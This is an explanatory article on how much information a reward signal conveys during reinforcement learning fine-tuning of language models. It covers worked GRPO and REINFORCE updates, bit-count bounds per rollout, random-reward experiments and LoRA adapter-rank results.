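# Measuring how much a training signal teaches during reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

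## What happens in one training step, and what could "learning" from it mean?

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning comes late in a language model's training. The model writes answers to prompts, a reward function scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model so that better-scoring answers become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model that imitates human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic checker that compares a final answer with the known correct answer or runs a program against tests. The RLVR score is usually 1 or 0.

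Supervised training gives a model the correct text word by word, while a verifiable reward gives it one number for a whole answer, however long. To judge how much the model learned from that number, people running the training can check the logs for average reward, loss, and the distance between successive versions of the model. These measures often conflict because they track different things, several of which could reasonably be called "learning".

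### From prompt to new policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer y to a prompt x gives π(y | x), the probability of that answer. A policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers. The model's weights θ, the adjustable numbers inside the network, determine this distribution.

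In one step, the trainer takes a prompt and samples a group of several complete answers, called rollouts, from the current policy. The checker gives each rollout a reward r, and the trainer subtracts a baseline b, often the group's mean reward, to get the rollout's advantage. It then computes the gradient of each rollout's log-probability, ∇ log π(y | x), which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that rollout's probability fastest. It multiplies each gradient by the advantage, averages over the group, and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction. Rollouts with rewards above the baseline become more likely, and those with rewards below it become less likely.

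Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the classic form of this rule, REINFORCE, which in the present notation is

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x),

where α is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. The rule follows from wanting to raise the expected reward, Σ π(y | x) r(y), summed over all possible answers. Differentiating gives Σ ∇π(y | x) r(y), which nobody can compute, since the sum runs over every answer the model could write. But ∇π equals π ∇ log π, so the sum is also the average of r ∇ log π over the policy's own answers, and a handful of samples can estimate an average. As Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, points out, this is why the factor π never appears in the code: likelier answers simply turn up more often in the batch. The baseline costs nothing on average, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the average of b ∇ log π is therefore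 b times the gradient of a constant, which is zero. It does cut the noise.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, takes the baseline from the group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Full GRPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of new to old probability instead of by the log-probability. It clips that ratio near 1 to limit how far several gradient steps on one batch can move the policy. On the first gradient step, the ratio is exactly 1 and the gradient is the same as REINFORCE's.

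Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, where the standard deviation is small. They also object to dividing each rollout's contribution by its length, as GRPO does, which reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions and keeps Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean.

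### One update by hand

The smallest example that shows all this has one prompt and two outcomes, correct and incorrect. The pass rate p is the probability that a rollout earns the reward. A single weight θ, called a logit, sets it through p = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient of the log-probability is then 1 − p for a correct rollout and −p for an incorrect one.

Let p = 0.25, so θ = −1.099, and let a group of four rollouts earn the rewards 0, 0, 1, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Without the division, the correct rollout has advantage 0.75 and contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Each incorrect one has advantage −0.25 and contributes (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.0625, which is positive: making a wrong answer less likely makes the right one more likely. The average of the four contributions is 0.1875. With a learning rate of 1 (far larger than anyone would use on a real network)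 the two versions of the update come out like this:

| | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage, correct rollout | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Advantage, each incorrect rollout | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Change in θ | 0.1875 | 0.433 |
| New pass rate | 0.287 | 0.339 |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when k of G rollouts are correct, the GRPO update in this example is exactly √(k(G − k))/G, which is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the update is the square of that. In a group of eight, an even split gives 0.50 with the division and 0.25 without it, while a single success gives 0.33 and 0.11, so removing the division makes the single success count for less relative to the even split. A group whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect gives zero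 either way. For a real network, the same factor multiplies the difference between the average gradient of the correct rollouts and that of the incorrect ones. The proof covers rewards of 0 or 1 and the first gradient step on a batch, and does not cover clipping.

It is less clear how much the choice matters in practice. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 such one-logit prompts, with difficulties drawn from a real mathematics dataset. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter had reached a mean pass rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without. Some of that gap may be due to larger steps, because the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards never exceeds 0.5, and dividing by it therefore makes every step at least twice as large at an equal learning rate. For a one-billion-parameter language model trained for 80 steps on school arithmetic problems, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026)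 reports accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 for Dr. GRPO in two runs with different random seeds, against 0.526 for standard GRPO. The difference between the two seeds is about as large as the difference between the methods.

### Four quantities

Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome. It is the average of log₂(1/P), in bits, where P is the probability of the outcome that occurs. For a yes/no outcome with probability p of yes, this is the binary entropy h(p), which is 0.81 bits at p = 0.25.

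Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two variables are the reward and the rollout's correctness. A perfect checker removes all 0.81 bits of uncertainty about correctness. If the checker is wrong 10% of the time, on correct and incorrect rollouts alike, the mutual information falls to 0.41 bits. If it answers at random, the mutual information is zero. A yes/no reward can carry at most 1 bit.

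The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over samples from P. It is zero only when P and Q are identical, and swapping them usually changes the value. For the update without the division, which raised the pass rate from 0.25 to 0.287, KL(new‖old) is 0.0035 nats and KL(old‖new) is 0.0034 nats. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. A KL divergence between the policies just before and just after one update is called the step divergence. Trainers can calculate it exactly when there are only two outcomes, but they have to estimate it from samples for a language model.

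The Fisher matrix F relates a change in the weights to the resulting change in the policy. It is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by its own transpose. A small weight change δ produces a KL divergence of about ½ δᵀFδ. With a single logit, F is the number p(1 − p), which is 0.1875 at p = 0.25. Here δ is also 0.1875, but only because of the learning rate and because the group's success rate matches p. The formula gives ½ × 0.1875 × 0.1875² = 0.0033 nats, slightly below both exact values.

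### Four things called learning

"Learning" from a training step can mean four things. It can mean the information received about what earns the reward, which mutual information measures. It can mean the change in the policy, for which KL divergence is the natural measure, or the change in the weights, which is the size of δ. It can also mean a gain in ability on problems outside the training set, which only a test on such problems can measure.

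In the worked example, the four error-free verdicts carried at most 3.2 bits of information about which rollouts were correct, and the policy moved by 0.005 bits. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Halving the learning rate would cut the policy's movement to about a quarter without changing the information in the verdicts.

The size of a weight change also doesn't determine how much the policy changes. The same δ of 0.1875 that moved the policy by 0.0033 nats at p = 0.25 would move it about one nineteenth as far at p = 0.99, where F is only 0.0099. If the network computed its logit as the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would leave the policy unchanged.

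A policy can also move a good deal while ability stays where it was. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, generated fresh arithmetic problems that no model could have seen before, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on 700 of them, with 300 held back for validation. When the reward reflected how close the answer was to the true value, performance rose steadily, past the best of 16 attempts by the original model. When a coin toss decided the reward, training became unstable and brought no reliable gain. The answers changed all the same. On ten-step problems the textual overlap between answers before and after coin-toss training was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.60 for the same treatment on MATH-500, a standard benchmark. Some of that difference may reflect answers that varied more to begin with. But the KL divergence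 between the original and trained models was higher on the arithmetic too. (Wu and colleagues write it as KL(base‖fine-tuned), though their key to the symbols swaps the two models.)

In the two-outcome example, even a meaningless reward moves the policy. If the coin rewards two of the three incorrect rollouts and nothing else, the advantages are ±0.5 and the update without the division is −0.125. The pass rate then drops from 0.25 to 0.227, though a different toss could have raised it.

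Random rewards can also raise accuracy. They raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards, according to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Wu and colleagues attribute this to memorised test problems, since the model, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Memorisation can hardly be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, report gains from a coin-toss reward on synthetic problems. They used saved checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2. One checkpoint, from soon after the switch to a more curated data mix, gained 26.8 points on average over eight runs, but the mean change per checkpoint ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve checkpoints from that phase. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes earlier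 findings on random rewards as similarly conflicting. The cause is still disputed, but Mao, Yu and colleagues prove that a coin-toss reward has zero mutual information with correctness, so a rise in accuracy cannot by itself prove that the reward conveyed which answers were right.

The opposite failure, in which the reward is informative but the update does not use it, can be shown by arithmetic alone. At p = 0.25, all four rollouts are wrong in 0.75⁴, or 32%, of groups. The checker grades all four correctly, but every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and GRPO does not change the weights. With the same four grades, REINFORCE with a fixed baseline of 0.25 would have raised θ by 0.0625.

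Something similar seems to happen on a larger scale. Mao and colleagues gave correct rewards to a very early OLMo-2 checkpoint, after 34 billion tokens of pre-training, and its accuracy on synthetic arithmetic rose by 0.4 points. A checkpoint from the end of pre-training, after 3,896 billion tokens, started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points. The early model may have improved so little because it almost never succeeded and so received almost no information. A second comparison weakens this explanation, since two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs under the same correct rewards. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because models with equal test accuracy can have different pass rates during training, and once one model begins to improve, its groups more often contain both correct and incorrect answers, so its rewards carry more information. Still, a more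 than sixfold difference in final accuracy is hard to attribute to the reward alone.

### Why the loss is no guide

In supervised training, the loss is the average of −log π over a fixed set of correct texts. If it falls on held-out text, the model predicts that text better. Policy-gradient code also minimises a quantity called a loss, the average of −A log π over the batch, and people used to supervised training tend to interpret it the same way.

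OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of an introductory course on reinforcement learning, states that "The loss function means nothing" and gives two reasons not to treat it as a measure of learning. First, the data come from the current policy, so each update changes the distribution over which the next loss is averaged. Second, the loss's value does not approximate the expected reward. Only its gradient is meaningful, and only at the weights that generated the batch. Minimising the loss further on the same batch can badly degrade performance.

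The worked example confirms this. For the group with rewards 0, 0, 1, 0 and no division, the loss is exactly −0.1875 θ, a straight line with no lowest point. Its slope gives the update computed above, and its value at p = 0.25 is 0.21. Suppose training succeeds, and later groups of four contain two correct rollouts at p = 0.5, three at p = 0.75 and finally four. The loss then goes from 0.21 to 0, to −0.21, and back up to 0. It is zero for a policy that always fails, one that is right half the time and one that always succeeds. GRPO's loss is even less informative. On the first gradient step, every probability ratio is 1 and the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the printed loss is zero for any policy, apart from any added KL penalty.

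Practitioners run into this often enough that von Csefalvay (2026), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, advises them to stop watching the loss curve. He notes that the loss can shrink because the answers have all become similarly mediocre. His advice holds without his other argument, that clipping can make the loss rise as the model improves. That argument is less convincing because clipping flattens the objective for a good rollout but does not reverse it.

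OpenAI's chapter recommends watching the average reward instead. That tracks the optimization objective, but it doesn't measure ability when the reward is faulty. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained on labels that were entirely model-generated noise received an average reward 149% higher than on clean labels, but its evaluation accuracy got worse.

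## How many bits can a reward carry?

"Learning" can mean several things, but only the information received about the reward has an upper limit that can be proved in a few lines. A 0/1 reward carries at most 1 bit, so one rollout can give a language model at most 1 bit of information about the reward, however long the answer is. People have drawn much larger conclusions from this limit, including that reinforcement learning (RL) delivers up to a million times less information than pre-training for the same computation. Whether those conclusions follow depends on what the bits are about, which the slogan "one bit per episode" doesn't specify.

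### The data-processing bound

John Schulman gives the proof in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article on LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a large model by training a small set of added weights. He treats a rollout and its reward as a message about an unknown reward function R, the rule that gives every possible answer its reward. The model never receives this message directly. It receives the update that the trainer computes from it, which in REINFORCE (leaving out the learning rate) is

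G = S · Adv.

Here S is the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) and Adv is the advantage. Statisticians call S the score, but it is unrelated to the checker's score. G and S each contain one number per model weight, while Adv is a single number.

I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, and H(X) is the entropy of X. Everything below is conditional on the training history, meaning the current weights and all earlier rollouts and rewards.

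The trainer computes G from S and Adv. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, holds that processing a signal can't add information about its source. So G can't contain more information about R than S and Adv contain together:

I(G; R) ≤ I(S, Adv; R).

The information in a pair is the information in one member plus whatever the other adds to it:

I(S, Adv; R) = I(S; R) + I(Adv; R | S).

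The policy writes the whole rollout before the checker sees it, so S alone reveals nothing new about R, and I(S; R) is zero. What remains is the information in the advantage, and no variable can carry more information than its own entropy:

I(G; R) ≤ I(Adv; R | S) ≤ H(Adv).

If the advantage can take B different values, its entropy H(Adv) is at most log₂ B bits. With a 0/1 reward and a fixed baseline, B is 2, so the maximum is 1 bit. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the answer or the number of weights.

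A multiple-choice question illustrates the inequality. Suppose there are four options that seem equally likely to be right, and the model picks one. The verdict "correct" identifies the right answer and carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while "incorrect" rules out only one option and carries log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits. The model is correct a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.81 bits, which is h(0.25). The update may change billions of weights, but the verdict only determines which of two possible updates the trainer makes for this rollout.

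As Schulman notes, the ceiling is zero if the starting policy never earns any reward, because the advantage then never varies.

A group baseline complicates the count slightly. In a group of four, a rollout's advantage (its reward minus the group mean) can take seven values (0, ±0.25, ±0.5 and ±0.75), so it can carry at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. Anything beyond 1 bit comes from the other three verdicts, which affect the mean. The four advantages together can't carry more than 4 bits because they depend on only four verdicts.

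This may explain why two sources define B differently when they give the ceiling per episode as log₂ B. Lu (2025), in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning*, summarises a parallel analysis by Yingru Li in which B is the batch size, whereas in Schulman's proof B is the number of values the advantage can take. With a 0/1 reward, a larger batch can raise that number only by bringing other rollouts' rewards into the advantage, so no single episode provides more information.

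### Several rollouts, one correct answer

Eight rollouts for one prompt produce eight verdicts but usually much less than 8 bits. Suppose the problem has exactly one correct final answer, the checker looks only at final answers, and a group of K rollouts ends in M distinct ones. Someone who has read the rollouts but not the verdicts already knows that rollouts with the same final answer will get the same verdict, and that at most one of the M answers is right. That leaves M + 1 possible patterns of verdicts: one for each answer that might be right, and one for the case where all are wrong. The whole group can therefore carry at most

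log₂(M + 1) bits,

and since M can't exceed K, at most log₂(K + 1). Eight rollouts that end in three distinct answers carry at most 2 bits. The four verdicts in the earlier worked example, with a ceiling of 3.2 bits when nobody looks at the answers, carry at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits about a single unknown answer.

A group reaches this ceiling only if all M + 1 patterns are equally likely. On hard problems it falls far short. If the answer is equally likely to be any of V possibilities, the exact figure is

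log₂ V − ((V − M)/V) · log₂(V − M).

When the answer is a whole number between 0 and 999 and the model makes eight different guesses, the rewards carry 0.09 bits, out of a maximum of 3.2. All eight guesses are almost always wrong, and the rewards then show only that the answer is one of the other 992 numbers.

The saving disappears when many different answers can pass. Two very different programs may both pass the tests, and knowing that one fails need not help us predict whether the other passes. M distinct programs then allow up to 2^M patterns of verdicts, so the ceiling returns to M bits.

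These limits reduce some published totals. Schulman counts 1 bit per rollout, which gives 320,000 bits for a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each. For R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, he gets 5.3 million bits. He uses both totals to argue that a small adapter can store everything RL can teach. If every problem had a single correct answer, the group bound would cut the first total to about 50,000 bits and the second to about 1.4 million.

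The size of the answer key also limits how much a run can learn about the answers, however many samples it draws. If all 10,000 answers were whole numbers from 0 to 999, the key would contain at most 10,000 × log₂ 1000, or about 100,000 bits, so a run couldn't extract 320,000 bits about it. Schulman presents his figures as upper bounds, and an overestimate doesn't hurt his argument about adapters, but the 320,000 bits are not a measurement of what the model learned.

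### Is the narrow channel a property of RL?

Schulman's claim started a dispute among machine-learning researchers on Twitter. Susan Zhang objected that one bit per episode results from the design choice to give a single yes/no reward for a whole answer, and isn't a fundamental limit on RL.

The same proof shows how much a different choice could add. Let the checker give a reward after every token, R₁ to R_T for an answer of T tokens, where the reward at position t can take A_t values. The update now depends on the reward function through the whole sequence of rewards, so the ceiling is the entropy of that sequence. The entropy of a sequence is never more than the sum of the entropies of its members, which gives

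I(G; R) ≤ log₂ A₁ + log₂ A₂ + … + log₂ A_T.

A yes/no reward at every token can carry at most T bits over T tokens. An artificial case reaches this limit. The target is a hidden string of T fair coin tosses, and the model guesses each toss and is then told whether it was right. Together, the guesses and verdicts reveal the whole string, which is T bits. For ten tosses, that is 10 bits, while a single verdict at the end on whether all ten guesses were right would carry 0.011 bits on average.

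Intermediate rewards raise the ceiling only if they contain new information. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, which repeats the verdict without adding information. More elaborate algorithms train a second network, called a value function, to predict the reward from a partial answer, and use its predictions to give each token a different advantage. That may direct the update much better, but the value function learned its predictions from earlier rewards, which belong to the history. A given rollout therefore still has only two possible sets of advantages, one for each verdict, and the ceiling stays at 1 bit. According to Lu, Li's analysis limits the information in per-token advantages to the entropy of the rewards across the rollout. If every reward except the last is always zero, that entropy is also at most 1 bit.

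Zhang's point therefore holds for the checker but not for the algorithm that uses the checker's output. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* argues for richer feedback using the example of research agents, which work for 5 to 30 minutes per task and leave logs of tool calls, reasoning and errors. Training then reduces all of this to one number, which omits where and why the attempt failed. The proposed remedy is for evaluators to write down the reasoning they have already done, which takes some extra effort.

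A finer numerical reward is a more modest option. A 32-bit number can carry at most 32 bits, though a model would probably extract no more than a few useful bits from it. A checker that gives partial credit based on how many of 10 tests pass has only 11 possible rewards, so it can carry at most 3.5 bits.

### A verdict compared with the answer itself

According to Schulman, the number of bits supervised learning provides grows with the number of tokens, while RL provides a constant number per episode. Ahmad Beirami argued that this is the wrong contrast because the benefit of a correct example depends on how rare correct answers are, not on length.

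If the policy gives the correct answer probability p, seeing that answer provides log₂(1/p) bits. Learning whether one rollout is correct provides h(p) bits, where h is the binary entropy function. To compare the two fairly, suppose there are 1/p possible answers, all equally likely to be correct, and the policy picks one uniformly at random.

| Pass rate p | Verdict on one rollout, h(p) | Being shown the answer, log₂(1/p) | Rollouts needed to find it, on average | Bits per rollout when found that way |
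|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.32 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.64 | 100 | 0.07 |

At p = 0.5 there are two possible answers, so learning that one is wrong tells the model as much as being shown the other. At p = 0.01, being shown the answer gives 82 times as much information as a right-or-wrong verdict does on average.

The advantage exists only if somebody else supplies the answer, as when a textbook author has already solved the problem. If the trainer has to find the answer by sampling from the policy, it takes 100 rollouts on average at p = 0.01, so the 6.64 bits come to 0.066 bits per rollout. That is slightly less than the 0.081 bits that a verdict on a fresh problem carries.

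Suppose one samples answers from a model, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them token by token. The model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information about the task is which answers passed, and policy gradients have that information too. A correct count of bits therefore doesn't predict that this method should far outperform policy gradients. This also answers an argument in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which claims that counting bits per token does predict this, and that the method does worse in practice.

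On average, a verdict never carries more information than the correct answer, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the verdict. The formulas can seem to contradict this at high pass rates. At p = 0.9, h(p) is 0.47 bits and log₂(1/p) is only 0.15. But h(p) is an average over both verdicts, while log₂(1/p) is the surprise when one particular answer, the one the policy favoured, turns out to be correct. If there are three possible answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, being shown the correct one carries 1.49 bits, averaged over which is correct, and a verdict on an answer sampled from the policy carries an average of 0.91. With only two possible answers, the averages are equal.

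Rishabh Agarwal made a related point in the dispute, arguing that one bit that confirms a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than one bit that confirms a one-in-ten solution. He is right that the two differ in information. The yes/no symbol is the same, but a one-in-a-million success carries 19.9 bits and a one-in-ten success carries 3.3. The ceiling of 1 bit still holds because it applies to the average verdict, and such unlikely successes add little to that average. At p = 0.000001, the average verdict carries 0.00002 bits.

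Whether a rarer success changes the weights more depends on the algorithm. REINFORCE with a baseline equal to the pass rate p gives a success the advantage 1 − p, which is 0.9 when the pass rate is one in ten and 0.999999 when it is one in a million. That barely reflects the difference in surprise. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the advantage of a rare success, but the group size limits how much. A single success among G rollouts has the advantage √(G − 1), or 3.9 in a group of 16, whether the true pass rate is one in ten or one in a million.

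### Bits per token

The figures become more striking once they account for the length of a rollout. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made the best-known estimate in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Singling out one token from a vocabulary of around 100,000 takes about 16 bits. If a model predicts from token frequencies alone, seeing the next token provides about 11 bits. Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training, when the model also uses the preceding text.

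For RL, he assumes that long reasoning typically takes more than 10,000 tokens per episode. DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a May 2025 version used about 23,000. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pre-training. For agents on long software tasks, he guesses that each episode takes a million generated tokens, which raises the ratio into the millions.

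Ord checks the 3 bits against the size of GPT-4, which he puts at 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, that is 3 bits of storage per token. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Schulman cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 would have room for 0.2 bits per token, and the gap between pre-training and RL with 10,000-token episodes would be a factor of 2,000 rather than 30,000. That is still large, but it compares what a model can retain from pre-training with the most that RL could deliver, and nobody knows how much of what RL delivers a model retains.

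Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, which a model may not reach in either kind of training, and that rewards with several levels could carry more information. He adds that bits differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, unlike the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He therefore allows that these arguments may be much weaker than they first seem. He guesses that the drawback will be a loss of breadth, as a model may become very good at what it trains on without picking up the many unplanned abilities that pre-training brought.

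*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* replies to Ord and to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued from the pass rate. On an ordinary scale from 0 to 1, h(p) is more than half a bit for any pass rate between 0.11 and 0.89. Patel objects that progress doesn't move evenly along that scale. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, the graph should give each one the same width. A model that guesses one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 starts at p = 0.00001 and needs five tenfold improvements to reach p = 1. At the start of each, a verdict carries 0.0002, 0.0015, 0.011, 0.08 and 0.47 bits, so the reward carries very little information for the first three. At the starting pass rate, the trainer would need about 300,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

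The weak part of this argument is the assumption that each tenfold increase in the pass rate takes the same amount of computation. The scaling laws behind it describe how a model's loss falls with computation, not directly how its pass rate rises. Near the top, it may make more sense to count tenfold reductions in the error rate, from 90% correct to 99% to 99.9%. That would stretch the high end of the graph, where a pass/fail verdict again carries little information, 0.08 bits at 99% and 0.01 at 99.9%. Even without the assumption, an untrained model almost never succeeds on hard tasks, and RL needs some other kind of training to get it started.

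The reply accepts both this and the count of bits. It describes RL as unable to teach a model language from scratch, and explains "mid-training", an extra round of next-token training on material that resembles the target task, as a way to raise the pass rate enough for RL to begin. Its author is puzzled that RL often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps. With R1-Zero's 512 rollouts per step, ten steps deliver at most 5,120 bits, the size of a short paragraph of plain text.

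The proposed answer is that these bits are more relevant to the task. Pre-training uses its bits to predict every token, and most tokens have little to do with success at any particular task. The RL objective is success itself, so the essay treats the single bit as all signal. The author marks the idea as speculative and assumes a perfectly specified reward. "All signal" is also an overstatement, because the essay mentions rollouts that fail over one bad tool call or a forgotten answer box, and a failing reward in those cases doesn't show whether the mathematics was wrong.

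Few bits can also be enough for a simpler reason. Making a model reliably do what it already does once in a thousand attempts amounts to selecting one option out of a thousand, which takes about 10 bits. If the same change in behavior helps with thousands of problems, a few thousand verdicts on the model's answers can raise accuracy substantially. However, those verdicts could not teach the behavior if the model never produced it.

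### What the bound does not cover

Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Aryaman Arora discussed whether an update carries more information when the answer is longer. Even if the reward is a single number, the gradient is a very long vector that depends on every token in the rollout.

The update from a single rollout can carry thousands of bits, but most of that information has nothing to do with the reward function. Suppose the policy is uncertain about each next token by half a bit on average. Recording which 10,000-token rollout was sampled then takes about 5,000 bits, and since practically every rollout has a different gradient, the update contains information about which one it was. Schulman's bound limits only the information about the reward function R. If a trainer could count the bits by which the weights had changed, they could find thousands per rollout without contradicting the bound. If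 the reward were a coin toss, all of those bits would come from the sampling and the coin.

The proof depends just as much on Schulman's reward function R being unknown. The pass rate measures how often rollouts succeed under whatever reward function is in force, not how uncertain we are about R. The two are easy to confuse because h(p) can describe either. Suppose a model answers "12" half the time and "13" half the time, and we know that exactly one is correct. The first verdict carries 1 bit because it shows which one. Later verdicts add no information, since anyone who has seen the first verdict can predict them from the new answers. Yet the pass rate is still close to 0.5 and h(p) is still close to 1, so adding up h(p) over 32 rollouts would give about 32 bits when the verdicts carry only 1 bit in total.

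Schulman's proof deals with this by taking the history as given, so that a verdict counts only for the information earlier verdicts didn't supply. The slogan omits that condition. An observer could simply remember the first verdict, but policy-gradient training has to change the policy gradually to fit it. In the one-logit example, with a learning rate of 1 and no division by the standard deviation, moving the pass rate from 0.5 to 0.99 takes a little over a hundred updates, even if every group's success rate matches the pass rate exactly. The one bit arrives at the start of those updates. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), an earlier theoretical paper, treats which information an agent should seek, how it should seek it and what it should retain as separate questions. In plain policy-gradient training, the sampling and the step size determine all three.

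If the trainer had known from the start that the answer was 12, no verdict would have carried any information about R, but the model would still have needed the same hundred updates. Many verifiable rewards are also known in advance. A multiplication checker, for example, is a few lines of code that anyone can read, but a model that can't multiply still has to learn how.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which learned only from the rules and its own play. The rules are short and fully known, so by the usual measures of information AlphaZero learned almost nothing, yet it became superhuman. Its training differs from pure policy-gradient training because its network also learns to imitate the moves its search selects, which are a far richer signal than the result of a game. But the search computes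 those moves from the rules and the network, and adds no Shannon information about the rules either.

Finzi and colleagues trace the paradox to the theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could deduce perfect play from the rules, so nothing that follows from the rules would be new to it. A real network has to compute what follows, so the result can be new to it. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They suggest estimating it roughly by the area under the loss curve above its final level. This estimate requires a loss whose value is meaningful, which policy-gradient training lacks.

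The bound also has practical limits. Schulman restricts it to policy-gradient methods, since an algorithm that also learned to predict its observations could take in much more from each episode. The step that sets I(S; R) to zero also requires that the rollout contain no information about the reward function. A model that writes out a solution and submits it meets this condition, but a coding agent that runs tests and reads the results as it works does not, if the same tests later decide the reward. The error messages are then part of the rollout and affect what the agent writes next, so S depends on R and the proof no longer gives a ceiling of 1 bit.

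## Do experiments bear out the bit count?

A 0/1 reward can deliver at most 1 bit per rollout. This limit doesn't show how much of that information a model keeps, or how much it needs in order to improve. Nobody knows how to measure the retained bits from a network's weights, but researchers can restrict how much a training run can store and check whether the model still improves. If the reward delivers little information, a very small storage capacity should be enough.

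### Adapters as a storage limit

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the method that prompted Schulman's proof, imposes such a restriction. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by large matrices of weights. LoRA freezes each matrix W and adds a correction:

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a constant, B has only r columns and A has only r rows. The trainer adjusts B and A and nothing else. The number r is the rank of the adapter. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192.

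In supervised training, rank behaves like a limit on storage. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on two large sets of example answers, using adapters with ranks from 1 to 512. High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, and they did so sooner the lower their rank. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports a similar pattern in memorisation tests, where an adapter of a given rank can learn only a limited amount and a higher rank raises that limit.

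A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has about 3 million parameters. At the estimated 2 bits per parameter, it could store about 6 million bits. A language model's loss on fine-tuning text is typically about 1 bit per token, so about 6 million tokens would fill the adapter. Schulman's total of 320,000 bits for a run on the competition problems in MATH is about 5% of that capacity. His total of 5.3 million bits for R1-Zero would nearly fill the adapter, but R1-Zero is a far larger model, and its rank-1 adapter would be larger too.

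By this arithmetic, rank 1 should be enough for reinforcement learning, and in Thinking Machines' experiments it was. They trained the Llama model on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using a plain policy gradient with the group mean as baseline. They chose Llama because Qwen's pre-training had already included data that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what the model learned from the reward. After they tuned the learning rate for each condition, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, to within the noise of the runs. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder set. Adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning followed almost identical learning curves, with similar results on AIME problems outside the training set. With both adapters and full fine-tuning, the answers grew longer, and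 the models began to backtrack and check their own work.

### Few bits, or an easy problem?

If the reward delivers few bits, a small adapter is enough. But a small adapter's success doesn't show that the reward delivered few bits, because a small adapter would also be enough if the model only needed to adjust skills it already had slightly, however much information the reward carried.

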